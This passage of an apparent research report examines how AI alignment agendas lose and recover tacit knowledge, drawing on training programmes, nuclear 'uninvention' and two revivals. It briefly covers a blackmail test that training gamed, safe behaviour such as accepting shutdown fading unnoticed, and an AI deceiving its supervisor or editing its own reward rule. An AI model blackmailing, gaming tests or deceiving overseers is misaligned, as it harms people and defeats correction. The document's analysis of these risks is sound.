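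### How companies lose the knowledge

A company can lose know-how by reorganising a team, even if its files stay intact and most of its staff stay employed. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven members to other teams and made its leader "chief futurist". The case shows how easily a company can break up a small group, but it is not evidence that OpenAI lost any post-training skill, because the team promoted OpenAI's mission and is not described as training models.

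Employees also leave, taking their skill with them but not the data or the code, which a confidentiality agreement may forbid them to describe. If they join a competitor, their skill stays in the industry, but outside safety researchers still have no access to it. A funder trying to revive a safety method might find the right people and still be unable to learn what they did. There seem to be no published figures on how much post-training knowledge companies lose when employees leave.

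Knowledge can become obsolete too. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety data was ordinary chats, which had been enough for chatbots but was not enough for agents that use tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the old training tasks helped, even though the tasks didn't require them. Staff who knew how to make good chat data had to learn which of their skills still applied. Some teams at leading companies told MATS Research that their processes had "completely changed" within three years, largely because AI agents now write much of the code.

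Some of this forgetting is harmless. OpenAI used to instruct models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but newer models learn to do this during reinforcement learning, so nobody needs to preserve the skill of writing that instruction.

### What commercial use would not protect

A sceptic could reply that post-training needs no help from safety funders. Companies have to post-train every model they sell, so they would keep hundreds of people in practice even if all safety grants ended. Customers want assistants that follow instructions and report honestly on their work, and a company whose agent blackmailed somebody would lose business. The sceptic is probably right about the general skill of turning a pretrained model into a useful assistant. That skill is unlikely to fall out of use while companies sell AI models, and the open recipes also record it.

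The argument is weaker for failures that customers rarely see. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike those in training, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios resembling the test. A company that cared only about the published score could have stopped at the first result. Knowing which tests to keep out of training, and when to distrust a good score, has little immediate commercial value.

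Commercial training may also remove safe behaviour without anyone noticing. In De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, the model's scores on science questions recovered while its safer behaviour disappeared. A team that measured only what customers pay for would have seen steady improvement. The same could happen to a model's tendency to accept correction or shutdown, which ordinary users seldom test.

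Safety funders could therefore leave most post-training to the companies and pay independent groups to repeat safety tests after every stage of training. These groups could start with OLMo and Apertus, whose developers publish the intermediate models. Only the companies can give them the access they would need to learn whether the results hold for the most capable systems.

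## What alignment training programmes can and cannot teach

Training programmes give newcomers different amounts of contact with practitioners, so comparing them gives some idea of which skills the field has codified. A skill has been codified if people can learn it from written exercises without a mentor. The comparison is rough because newcomers may need a mentor for deadlines, encouragement and job references rather than for knowledge.

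### From exercises to a named mentor

Anyone can work through the online exercises of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, alone and without speaking to a teacher. ARENA also teaches this material in London, in a full-time course of four weeks, or five with an optional introduction to neural networks. Participants program in pairs, and teaching assistants help when they get stuck. In the interpretability week they rebuild the results of well-known papers, including work on the John and Mary grammar task. They then write reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO, design tests of language models, and spend the final week on a project of their own.

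The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) offers projects instead of a syllabus. Participants work remotely on a mentor's project for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, or about 65 to 260 hours in total. In 2025 SPAR also required a midterm and a final report. Kairos, which runs the programme, says each round has more than 400 participants and 130 mentors. SPAR's founders set a lower bar for mentors than MATS did because they thought graduate students and some MATS scholars could guide teams of undergraduates.

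MATS offers the most contact of the three. Its fellows work full time for 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, on a project they plan with a mentor. They write a research plan, present a poster and meet regularly with a research manager, who helps when a project stalls. According to MATS (2026), about three quarters of fellows stay for a further 6 to 12 months.

Some mentors add their own training. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda's applicants first spent about a month online, where they watched him do research live, discussed open problems and programmed together. They then worked in pairs on a short research project, and he chose 10 of the 30 to continue. But even at MATS, a mentor's time is limited. The median scholar that winter reported two hours of communication a week with their mentor, about 20 hours over the ten weeks the programme then lasted.

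Training programmes cover the four agendas unevenly. ARENA's course in early 2026 spent a week on interpretability and part of another on RLHF, but had no week on debate or agent foundations. Someone who wanted to learn those had to rely on the papers or find a mentor. MATS's mentors in winter 2023–24 included Julian Michael and David Rein, who have both run debate experiments, and Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy reported that an earlier round of MATS led to someone being hired to work on that agenda.

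### What participants report

ARENA's report on the January and February 2026 course covers all 29 participants. They rated their own skills out of 10 before the first day and again on the last day, and estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| One week of teaching | Before | After | Estimated weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals (optional) | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
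| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluating language models | 4.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 |

If *Cₐ* is the number of weeks needed to learn the material alone and *Cₚ* is the week of teaching, the tacit share is (3.2 − 1) / 3.2 = 0.69 for interpretability and 0.38 for evaluations. Both figures are probably too high. Nobody in the sample had studied the material alone, and *Cₚ* should include the teaching assistants' time. Some of the saving also had nothing to do with knowledge. For example, one participant said they had worked harder because they were there in person.

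Participants rated themselves higher on particular tasks, such as identifying a circuit or writing PPO, than on the subject as a whole, perhaps because they recognised that the exercises cover only part of it. Satisfaction scores are less informative, since people can enjoy a course without learning much. Average enjoyment was 9.7 out of 10, up from the 8.9 that ARENA reported for the previous round.

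MATS published an evaluation of its winter 2023–24 programme, which admitted 63 scholars from 429 applicants. Scholars rated themselves out of 10 at the beginning and end of the programme. Their average rating rose by 1.93 points for knowledge of other groups' agendas, 1.53 for technical skill, 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for the ability to explain how their work would make AI safer.

A taste score of 5 meant that a scholar could tell when they were stuck but could not necessarily find a better direction, and 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue good directions alone. The average gain was less than half the difference between these two scores. Mentors rated taste only once, halfway through, so their scores cannot confirm any improvement.

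The mentors predicted what 56 of the scholars could achieve within a year if they wanted to. They thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 9 could found a safety organisation. These are forecasts by people who had invested time in the scholars, and they do not show what the scholars went on to do.

Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of scholars, and half of the others chose their peers. Experiences of mentorship varied a good deal. One scholar said their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on direction, while another met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end and got most of their help elsewhere.

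Alumni surveys follow people for longer but miss many of them. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 46% replied. Of these 72 people, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni would be 36% if everyone who did not reply had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. MATS also followed up the 36 scholars in its 2024 extension and found that 75% had published a paper, a forum post or code.

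An unsigned analysis on a website not run by MATS reports results from a third-quarter 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni. Of those who said how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Its conclusion that connections and credentials mattered more than skills holds only if the last three answers are added together. In 2026, MATS announced that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working directly in AI safety or security.

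There seems to be no published survey of SPAR's outcomes. The programme lists past participants' successes, including papers at major conferences and jobs in AI safety, but doesn't say how many participants achieved them.

### Did they already have the judgment?

Programmes that chose people who already had good judgment could produce many of these results without teaching them much. None of the three has published a comparison with a control group. At MATS in winter 2023–24, 37% of scholars said they would have spent the winter on alignment research anyway, most of them without a mentor.

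Selection has since become much stricter. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, according to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, a page of the same unsigned analysis. Some applicants have already done other programmes, and ARENA (2025) counts MATS scholars among its alumni. MATS staff accept part of the selection explanation. They considered ten weeks too short to train a researcher from scratch, and found it more reliable to choose people who were already close to being researchers.

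MATS tests applicants for research taste before admission. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports on 393 applicants for summer 2026 who assessed an imaginary research direction. Among those whose answers exceeded expectations, 47% were shortlisted by at least one mentor's group, compared with 12% of those whose answers fell below expectations. It is less clear that the test measures taste, because another 24 applicants, whom the graders flagged for misusing AI tools, scored as highly on average as the best group of honest applicants.

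Other evidence suggests that MATS cannot select good researchers very accurately. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data with the ratings mentors later gave. The data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive rounds of 55 to 67 fellows each. In the wider analysis of MATS (2026) selection, a coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

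These weak correlations do not rule out selection. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and if nearly all of them were already good, their applications would predict little about the remaining differences between them. The ratings are also imprecise. Mentors scored fellows on four separate qualities, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that the four scores mostly rose and fell together, as they would if mentors were recording a general impression.

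MATS could test the explanation fairly cheaply. It could hold a lottery among applicants whom mentors considered equally good, and two years later compare those who were admitted with those who were not. Researchers who did not know who had attended could judge the two groups' project proposals. Even without a lottery, about 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026 would make a useful comparison group.

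Until someone does this, selection probably accounts for much of the alumni's career success, because the programmes choose people who already had good prospects. Selection explains less of what people learn at ARENA, where participants who had never traced a circuit learned to do so, though they may overestimate how well. Research taste is an intermediate case, because the reported gain is modest and scholars may have had most of their taste when they arrived.

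### What employers still cannot find

Employers have a different view of the programmes because they see what people can do afterwards. In early 2024 MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, organisation leaders and funders, and described three types of researcher:

- Connectors think of new research directions and link theory to experiments.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results.
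- Amplifiers understand the research well enough to manage people and projects.

Safety teams at the largest AI companies mostly wanted Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations of 10 to 30 people particularly needed Amplifiers. Iterators with strong technical skills were fairly easy to train, although those from other fields could need six months or more. Connectors took the longest to train because they developed their ideas by reading widely and arguing regularly with experienced researchers, who had little time to spare.

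Few organisations wanted to hire Connectors. This is partly because of who was interviewed, since a small organisation built around its founder's idea has little use for a second founder. A dormant agenda needs a Connector much more, because it may have many unfinished experiments and nobody who can tell which still matter.

At the end of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Its report describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Some organisations said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether a researcher could work well without close supervision. If employers cannot judge this after three months, the scholars' own ratings of their independence deserve little weight.

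The main obstacle to training more people was a shortage of senior researchers. Each could supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hired people who needed little help. AI agents had not removed this obstacle. Senior engineers noticed when an agent's code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and someone had to rewrite it later. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

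Outside programmes also cannot teach people to build safety measures into commercial models, because only company staff can study that work. MATS Research suggests giving fellows large codebases to practise on, which would help them learn the engineering but not how to balance safety against a model's other abilities.

Both studies summarise impressions without counting how many people held each view. MATS also runs a mentoring programme, so it has an interest in finding that mentors are essential. However, the shortage of senior researchers is not an especially convenient finding for MATS, because its fellows are mostly junior.

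### From running a tool to posing a problem

Together, the surveys and interviews suggest an order in which courses transfer skills, but this is an inference, and much of the evidence is self-reported.

| Skill | How well a course transfers it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running a standard tool on a known problem | Well | Confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7 at ARENA |
| Writing a published algorithm | Well | Confidence in writing PPO rose from 5.5 to 9.0 at ARENA |
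| Designing a test of a language model | Fairly well | Confidence rose from 6.4 to 9.3 at ARENA, with no outside check |
| Writing a research plan and grant proposal | Fairly well, with feedback | At MATS, 69% lacked confidence at the start and 82% had it at the end; a funder accepted 30 of 42 applications |
| Understanding other groups' agendas | Partly | The largest self-rated gain at MATS, but 57% wanted fewer organised discussions |
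| Choosing and changing research direction | Poorly without a mentor | A modest self-rated gain at MATS; employers find the skill hard to cultivate |
| Building safety measures into a commercial model | Not outside the company | Interviews by MATS Research |
| Posing a new problem | Unknown | No measurements; interviewees in 2024 thought it took long periods of debate |

Feedback explains much of this order. An exercise has a known answer, so a student can find a mistake within minutes. A grant proposal has no single right answer, but MATS gave scholars a marking scheme, a workshop with a grantmaker, and comments from alumni. Feedback is slowest on the choice of a research question, which is why Nanda recommends learning from a mentor's verdicts.

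Understanding of the field is harder to classify. Reading lists cover much of it, but one MATS alumnus described learning it as "an osmosis process" involving seminars, peers, mentors and conversations at parties. Another said the most valuable part of MATS was absorbing how experienced researchers saw the world. Some of this is relational knowledge that a better reading list could include, but the rest is probably collective.

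What programmes can teach also changes over time. Attribution graphs were a specialist method in 2025, when Anthropic's researchers used them in a published study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. By early 2026, ARENA had written exercises that let beginners practise the technique. Wentworth's workshops suggest that teachers can turn some higher-level skills into exercises too, although the hardest ones still relied on his own feedback.

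### Restarting an agenda without teachers

A syllabus would considerably shorten the early part of a revival. A newcomer with good exercises could learn an agenda's standard methods in weeks, and the exercises would cost little to store. But ARENA's staff warn that techniques can become obsolete within months, and in 2026 they hoped to hire someone to work on the material full time. Ten years after an agenda closed, its exercises might still run, but newcomers would have to work out which methods still applied to current models.

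The harder part is finding people who can teach what the exercises leave out. Suppose *T* people can teach an agenda, each supervises *m* newcomers a year, and a fraction *q* of the newcomers become able to teach. If nobody leaves, the number of teachers a year later is

*T(1 + mq)*

In a hypothetical example, each teacher trains three newcomers a year, and one of the three learns to teach. The number of teachers then doubles every year, so two teachers become 16 in three years. Starting with one teacher instead of two delays this by only a year. Starting with none is much worse, because growth cannot begin until somebody has learned the agenda from its artefacts well enough to teach it, and nobody can say how long that would take.

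Someone who knows the research may also teach it poorly, like the laboratory that passed on misleading electrode equations. In winter 2023–24, 16 of MATS's 23 mentors were new to the programme, and mentors estimated that the programme had improved their mentoring ability by 18% on average. Teaching also takes time from research. Of the mentors surveyed, 95% said that an additional scholar would have slowed their own projects, so a revived group with only two or three practitioners would have to choose between producing results and training successors.

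Other people can take over some of a mentor's work. MATS's research managers check on progress, help with planning and tell mentors about problems that scholars are reluctant to raise. The median mentor thought this support had increased what they accomplished by 10%. But 40% of the mentors with a manager suggested that more research experience would help the manager do the job, so even this supporting role benefits from knowledge of the field.

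Money would probably not be the main limit. MATS (2026) offers each fellow in its early 2027 programme $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. The 12-week total is a little over $60,000 at most, excluding housing, travel and staff. Ten such places in a revived agenda would cost a funder less than many AI companies spend on one senior researcher, but the funder would still have to find someone to supervise the fellows. Before shelving an agenda, the funder could therefore pay one or two practitioners to supervise a few newcomers each year, and ask the newcomers to write down every question the syllabus did not answer.

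## Whether conceptual or empirical agendas are easier to revive

Researchers who revive an agenda with no one to teach them have to start from the record it left, and how much that record helps may depend on the kind of research. Conceptual agendas such as agent foundations mostly leave definitions, arguments and proofs, while empirical agendas such as interpretability mostly leave results and tools. There are arguments that conceptual agendas would be harder to restart and arguments that empirical ones would be, and both start from the idea that people lose knowledge they stop using.

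### The uninvention argument

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, and his colleague Graham Spinardi made an ambitious version of this claim in 1995. People often say that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, because the physics will always be in textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that, in a qualified sense, people could. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the argument, which has four steps:

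1. Designing and building the weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics.
2. Nobody can pass on tacit knowledge entirely through documents, so people have to learn it from one another.
3. Skills decay without practice, and they die out if no new generation learns them.
4. If all design and production stopped for about two generations, anyone who wanted the weapons again would therefore have to reinvent them, because copying old plans would not be enough.

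They add that regaining a lost skill is not necessarily easier than acquiring it the first time. If so, *Cₐ*, the cost of working from artefacts alone, could be as high as *C₀*, the cost of starting from nothing.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. In a newspaper article that year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two researchers note that Soviet designers set out to copy the American bomb from a spy's detailed description. They still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. But the Soviet Union also had to produce the materials in a country devastated by war, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from missing skill. Britain took longer than the Americans too, although several British scientists had worked on the original, so having a few former practitioners did not make copying quick.

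MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgment. They were in a good position to know, but they had a professional interest in presenting their judgment as necessary.

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories, tried to record what its designers knew before they retired. In *wasting assets*, a 1997 article in the London Review of Books, MacKenzie predicted that the effort would only partly succeed. He wrote that even surviving blueprints become harder to use because production processes change in ways that are difficult to document.

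MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate their conclusion, and all three apply to research agendas. A later group knows from earlier attempts how hard the task is. It can draw on skills that survive in neighbouring fields, and it may find a simpler route than the original.

Loss of skill is only one reason an activity is hard to restart. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats it as one part of dismantling a larger system of materials, institutions and meanings. A research agenda likewise needs working tools, an employer and people who still want its questions answered.

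### How quickly the people disappear

MacKenzie and Spinardi were thinking of generations, but an agenda can lose its practitioners much sooner because they change jobs. Suppose a funder shelves an agenda with *N* practitioners and nobody trains replacements. Each practitioner becomes unavailable at a rate of 0.2 a year, for example by forgetting too much or by joining a company that forbids them to help. If they do so independently of one another, the chance that none is left after *t* years is

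*P = (1 − e^(−0.2t))^N*

After five years, the part in brackets is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. The probability that three people would all be unavailable is 0.63³, or about 25%.

| Years since shelving | Chance that none of 3 is left | Chance that none of 30 is left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | About one in a million |
| 10 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 95% | 57% |

The rate is an assumption, and it implies that half the practitioners are unavailable after about three and a half years. A larger group protects very well against losing everyone at first, but much less later. On average, the last of three people becomes unavailable after about 9 years and the last of thirty after about 20, so a group ten times as large lasts only about twice as long. The last person may also know only part of the work. If only three of the thirty have a particular skill, the column for three applies to that skill.

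The model is too optimistic when a single decision removes everyone, as could have happened when MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team. Let *c* be the chance of such an event during the period. Then

*P = c + (1 − c)(1 − e^(−0.2t))^N*

If *c* is 10% over five years, the chance of having nobody left is 33% for three people and 10% for thirty. Hiring more people into the same team cannot bring that chance below 10%. People who lose their jobs can remain available, as MIRI's researchers did by carrying on independently, but a closure makes everyone look for new work at once.

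People at different employers can also stop practising a skill at about the same time. A year after Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from complete reverse engineering, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda of splitting models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of studying what models think. One reason is that AI systems have behaved badly in ways that need investigating now.

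Both teams still employ interpretability researchers who could answer questions about the older work. But worrying behaviour by more capable AI models influenced both teams' decisions, so having practitioners at several companies protects a skill less than the independent model implies.

### How artefacts decay

MacKenzie wrote in his 1997 article that explicit knowledge is "effectively immortal" once it is written down. He also pointed out that a technology can fail when it loses its supporting infrastructure. For example, a washing machine is useless without electricity, or when a key part breaks and nobody can replace it.

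Unlike an essay, a language model experiment needs a good deal of infrastructure. Its software stops working if the programs it depends on change and nobody updates it. If the experiment used a company's model, the company may withdraw it. Data disappears when a website closes or a link breaks, and many of the code links that Hicsonmez and colleagues checked did not work.

An experiment cannot run if any one of its parts is missing, whereas a single remaining practitioner can still answer questions after the others have left. Suppose an experiment needs a library, a model and a dataset, and each has a 90% chance of surviving any given year. The chance that all three still work after five years is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%.

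But researchers can often replace a missing part by writing a new library or, for many purposes, using a different model. They can't do this when the question is about one particular model that outsiders never had. If Anthropic deleted Claude 3.5 Haiku, nobody could check the published account of how it answered the question about Dallas.

### Why conceptual work might be harder to revive

The case for this view has three premises:

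1. Conceptual researchers need to judge which definitions and simplifications matter, and they learn this mainly through contact with one another.
2. That contact ends when an agenda becomes dormant.
3. Newcomers cannot replace it by trial and error, because conceptual mistakes show late or not at all.

Some readers misunderstood MIRI's papers, which is evidence for the first premise. But Soares later wrote down some of the motives missing from the papers, so a better record might have helped those readers.

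Defenders of conceptual work can reply that old theory stays readable for decades, as Alan Turing's 1936 paper has, because it doesn't depend on software that needs updating. A newcomer also may not need the original framing if they can find a better one.

The third premise is harder to answer. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention archaeologists who believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint but cannot fully tell whether they work as their ancestors did. They can still test whether a flint is sharp by cutting something with it, but a theorist who rebuilds an old agenda from its papers has no comparable test and may have replaced a good question with a worse one.

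### Why empirical work might be harder to revive

Conceptual agendas may instead be easier to revive, because empirical researchers depend on particular tools, models and data, which become unusable or which their owners withdraw. On this argument, a newcomer without them can neither repeat the old experiments nor practise the skills behind them.

Newcomers to an empirical agenda can often practise on current models. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* used the TransformerLens library to study individual neurons in an open Google model. The project was part of an application to Neel Nanda's stream at MATS and took about 20 hours over eight days. It found that patterns often became easier to interpret when the analysis was narrowed to the neurons with the greatest effect on the output, though its author was unsure how widely this would hold. An applicant to a selective programme may already have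 had relevant skills, but the example still shows how quickly someone can get from a question about neurons to experimental results when the tools are public.

Newcomers learn well from experiments only if the results expose their mistakes. The history of neuron research suggests that a mistaken interpretation can persist for years, even among the people who made the original discovery.

### The return to single neurons

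A neuron is a unit inside a network that outputs a single number. Early interpretability researchers studied neurons one at a time and found some that seemed to represent recognisable concepts and others that responded to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers explained this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network with more concepts to store than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed concepts.

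In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence, which he had helped produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They and their colleagues presented it as an example of superposition in 2020. Cammarata now thinks it was ordinary generalisation, and adds that it was "the only one I ever saw".

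The 2020 article showed one such circuit, but readers could not tell whether the researchers had others. Anyone deciding how much to trust the example would have wanted to know. This was relational tacit knowledge, which Cammarata could have stated in one sentence at any time.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that later designers had introduced for other reasons, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the improved model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. For another part of his explanation, he returned to what he calls a forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper he had worked on, which described neurons growing related offshoots. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

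Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggested that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, where a neuron's positive and negative outputs count as separate poles. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two projects used different models and methods, so the difference does not measure how much the tools improved. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on what a researcher counts as one function.

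Single neurons were out of favour for about three years, counting from Anthropic's 2023 paper, but the idea never became fully dormant because a minority kept working on it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, cites neuron studies from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025 as well as recent ones.

The revival did not depend on an originator's help. Nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons could describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and then built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. None of the four had co-written the 2020 article.

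Anthropic also returned to the subject, partly through its fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reconsidered three reasons for abandoning neurons: they respond to unrelated inputs, their meaning seems to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread across many of them. Jasmine Shone, who did the work as a fellow, and Lisa Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output, not just at what activates it. They found that:

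- a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled
- a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers
- facts did involve many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

A second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons were useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

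Outsiders tested part of the new work within weeks. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in parts of one open model, and its loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore need a smaller share of its neurons and still leave a researcher with more of them to interpret.

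Other criticisms are harder to test. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes.

If Cammarata is right, experts misread their most famous example for about six years, even though they had the model and could run experiments on it. If he is wrong, many people have recently accepted another attractive mistake. Either way, a newcomer could quickly learn to measure neurons but might need years to discover that they had misinterpreted the measurements.

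### Approval-directed agents

The second revival is of the approval-directed agent, an idea that Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s. Such an agent would do only what its human supervisors would want it to do. Christiano hoped to build these agents with a family of training methods called iterated distillation and amplification.

In March 2026, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes returned to Christiano's idea in a post titled *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. He tries to salvage the idea without relying on those methods, which he has never believed would work well.

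In a 2018 essay, Abram Demski considers an AI that tries to maximise the output of a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. The AI could cheat by editing the rule so that it gives high scores. A designer can discourage this by making the AI evaluate its plans with the current rule, which will usually give a low score to any plan to edit it.

An AI that seeks a person's approval could cheat in a similar way by deceiving the person. Demski suggests that Christiano's idea applies the same remedy. The AI chooses the plan *p* that maximises

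*A_now(p)*, not *A_later(p)*

Here *A_now* is what the supervisor would think of the plan today, and *A_later* is what they would say after the AI had carried it out. If the plan involved brainwashing the supervisor, they might approve of the result afterward, but they would object to the plan beforehand.

Two problems remain. The AI would consider far too many plans for a person to inspect, so it would need a learned imitation of the supervisor, and that imitation could be inaccurate. The imitation would also be limited to the supervisor's understanding, so it would be unreliable for evaluating plans that involve new science.

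Byrnes rejects Christiano's solutions to these problems and offers an analogy from psychology. In it, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval but does not want to get it by tricking him, because as soon as he thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled. Byrnes attributes this to a hypothetical part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. He had used the concept in a 2025 post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, to explain why people do not always pursue their goals ruthlessly.

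Byrnes says he does not know whether the analogy could lead to a safe design or solve the two problems.

The idea had received little attention for up to eight years, counting from 2018, when Demski wrote his essay and someone compiled an overview of Christiano's work, though other people may have worked on it in the meantime. Byrnes reused the central idea and Demski's explanation of it, discarded the algorithms and added his own theory of the brain. He thanks one colleague for comments on a draft but mentions no help from Christiano or Demski, so the essays may have been enough for him to revive the idea.

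They were enough for a reader who knew the debate well, but strangers trying to revive the work would have a much harder task. Even a commenter on the same forum discussed the post for some time as though it were about how people could supervise more capable AIs. Byrnes explained that his point was narrower, and the commenter replied that they had not realised this. A reader who misunderstood a dormant agenda in the same way would have nobody to correct them.

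The commenter also asked what would correct the AI if the approval it imagined diverged from what was good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was only trying to understand how such motives work. This is a reasonable aim for an exploratory post, but it gives readers no way to check whether the revival has made progress.

### What predicts a revival

The two cases differ in many ways besides the conceptual–empirical label.

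| | Single neurons | Approval-directed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time out of favour | About three years, with some work throughout | Up to eight years |
| Who returned to the idea | An originator and at least two other teams | A researcher who had always doubted the original methods |
| What they reused | Old circuits, an old model design and public tools | The central idea and a 2018 essay |
| Help from the originators | Cammarata took part, but Arora and colleagues had started without him | None mentioned |
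| Outside scrutiny | New measurements within weeks | Comments, but no test |

Both revivals also began while the wider field was thriving, and both are known because somebody published them. Failed attempts to revive an agenda may go unrecorded, so these cases are weak evidence of how often revivals succeed.

These cases show that a conceptual agenda can be easy to restart. Byrnes needed some old essays and his own ideas, while the neuron researchers needed models, software and a lot of computing power. The conceptual revival was harder to assess, but slow feedback explains this better than the fact that the work was conceptual. Feedback speed also varied within the neuron work. Outsiders tested a claim about sparsity in weeks, but the field took years to reconsider its interpretation of a famous circuit. Conceptual researchers can sometimes get quick feedback too, for example when a computer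 checks a proof.

Openness also matters within each kind of research. Outsiders could still read MIRI's public theory but not its private research from the same period, although both were largely conceptual. Outsiders could test the neuron claims, which were empirical, on open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to companies' models with private designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

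Neither revival seems to have depended on how many of the original researchers were still available. It mattered more that people in neighbouring areas could understand the old work and had a reason to return to it, which fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about neighbouring skills. The original researchers would matter more if the whole field had shrunk, unless AI systems could take their place.

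Feedback and openness therefore seem to predict revival better than whether an agenda is conceptual or empirical. The number of practitioners probably does too, if it includes people in neighbouring fields. The conceptual or empirical label is still a useful first guess, because conceptual work tends to have slower feedback and empirical work tends to need more maintenance. Two revivals are too few to measure any of these effects. Someone could test them by taking the agendas that annual surveys of the field list as inactive, rating each on all four properties now, and checking in five years which have restarted.

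## Whether language models can record and revive research knowledge

Both of the revivals described above depended on people who still understood the old work. When such people have left the field, language models might be able to take their place. Models could draw out what practitioners know before an agenda closes, turn informal results into checked ones, rebuild experiments from papers and code, and supply judgment that the papers and code don't contain. They are already very good at some of this work, mainly where mistakes show up quickly.

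### Drawing knowledge out of practitioners

An AI interviewer could question a researcher for hours at little cost and keep asking until a stranger could follow the answers. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with alignment researchers. Interviews would miss anything practitioners do not realize they rely on, such as the short top lead in the TEA laser. The best evidence from 2026 concerns recovering knowledge from recorded work.

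Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built an AI agent that writes code from a machine-learning paper and tries to fill in what the paper omits. They borrowed Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge and gave the agent a way to recover each:

- For relational knowledge, it compares the paper with the code of related papers.
- For somatic knowledge, it runs its own code and revises it according to the errors and scores.
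- For collective knowledge, it looks for habits shared by groups of similar programs.

On 40 recent papers, the performance of the agent's code differed from that of the official code by about 10% on average.

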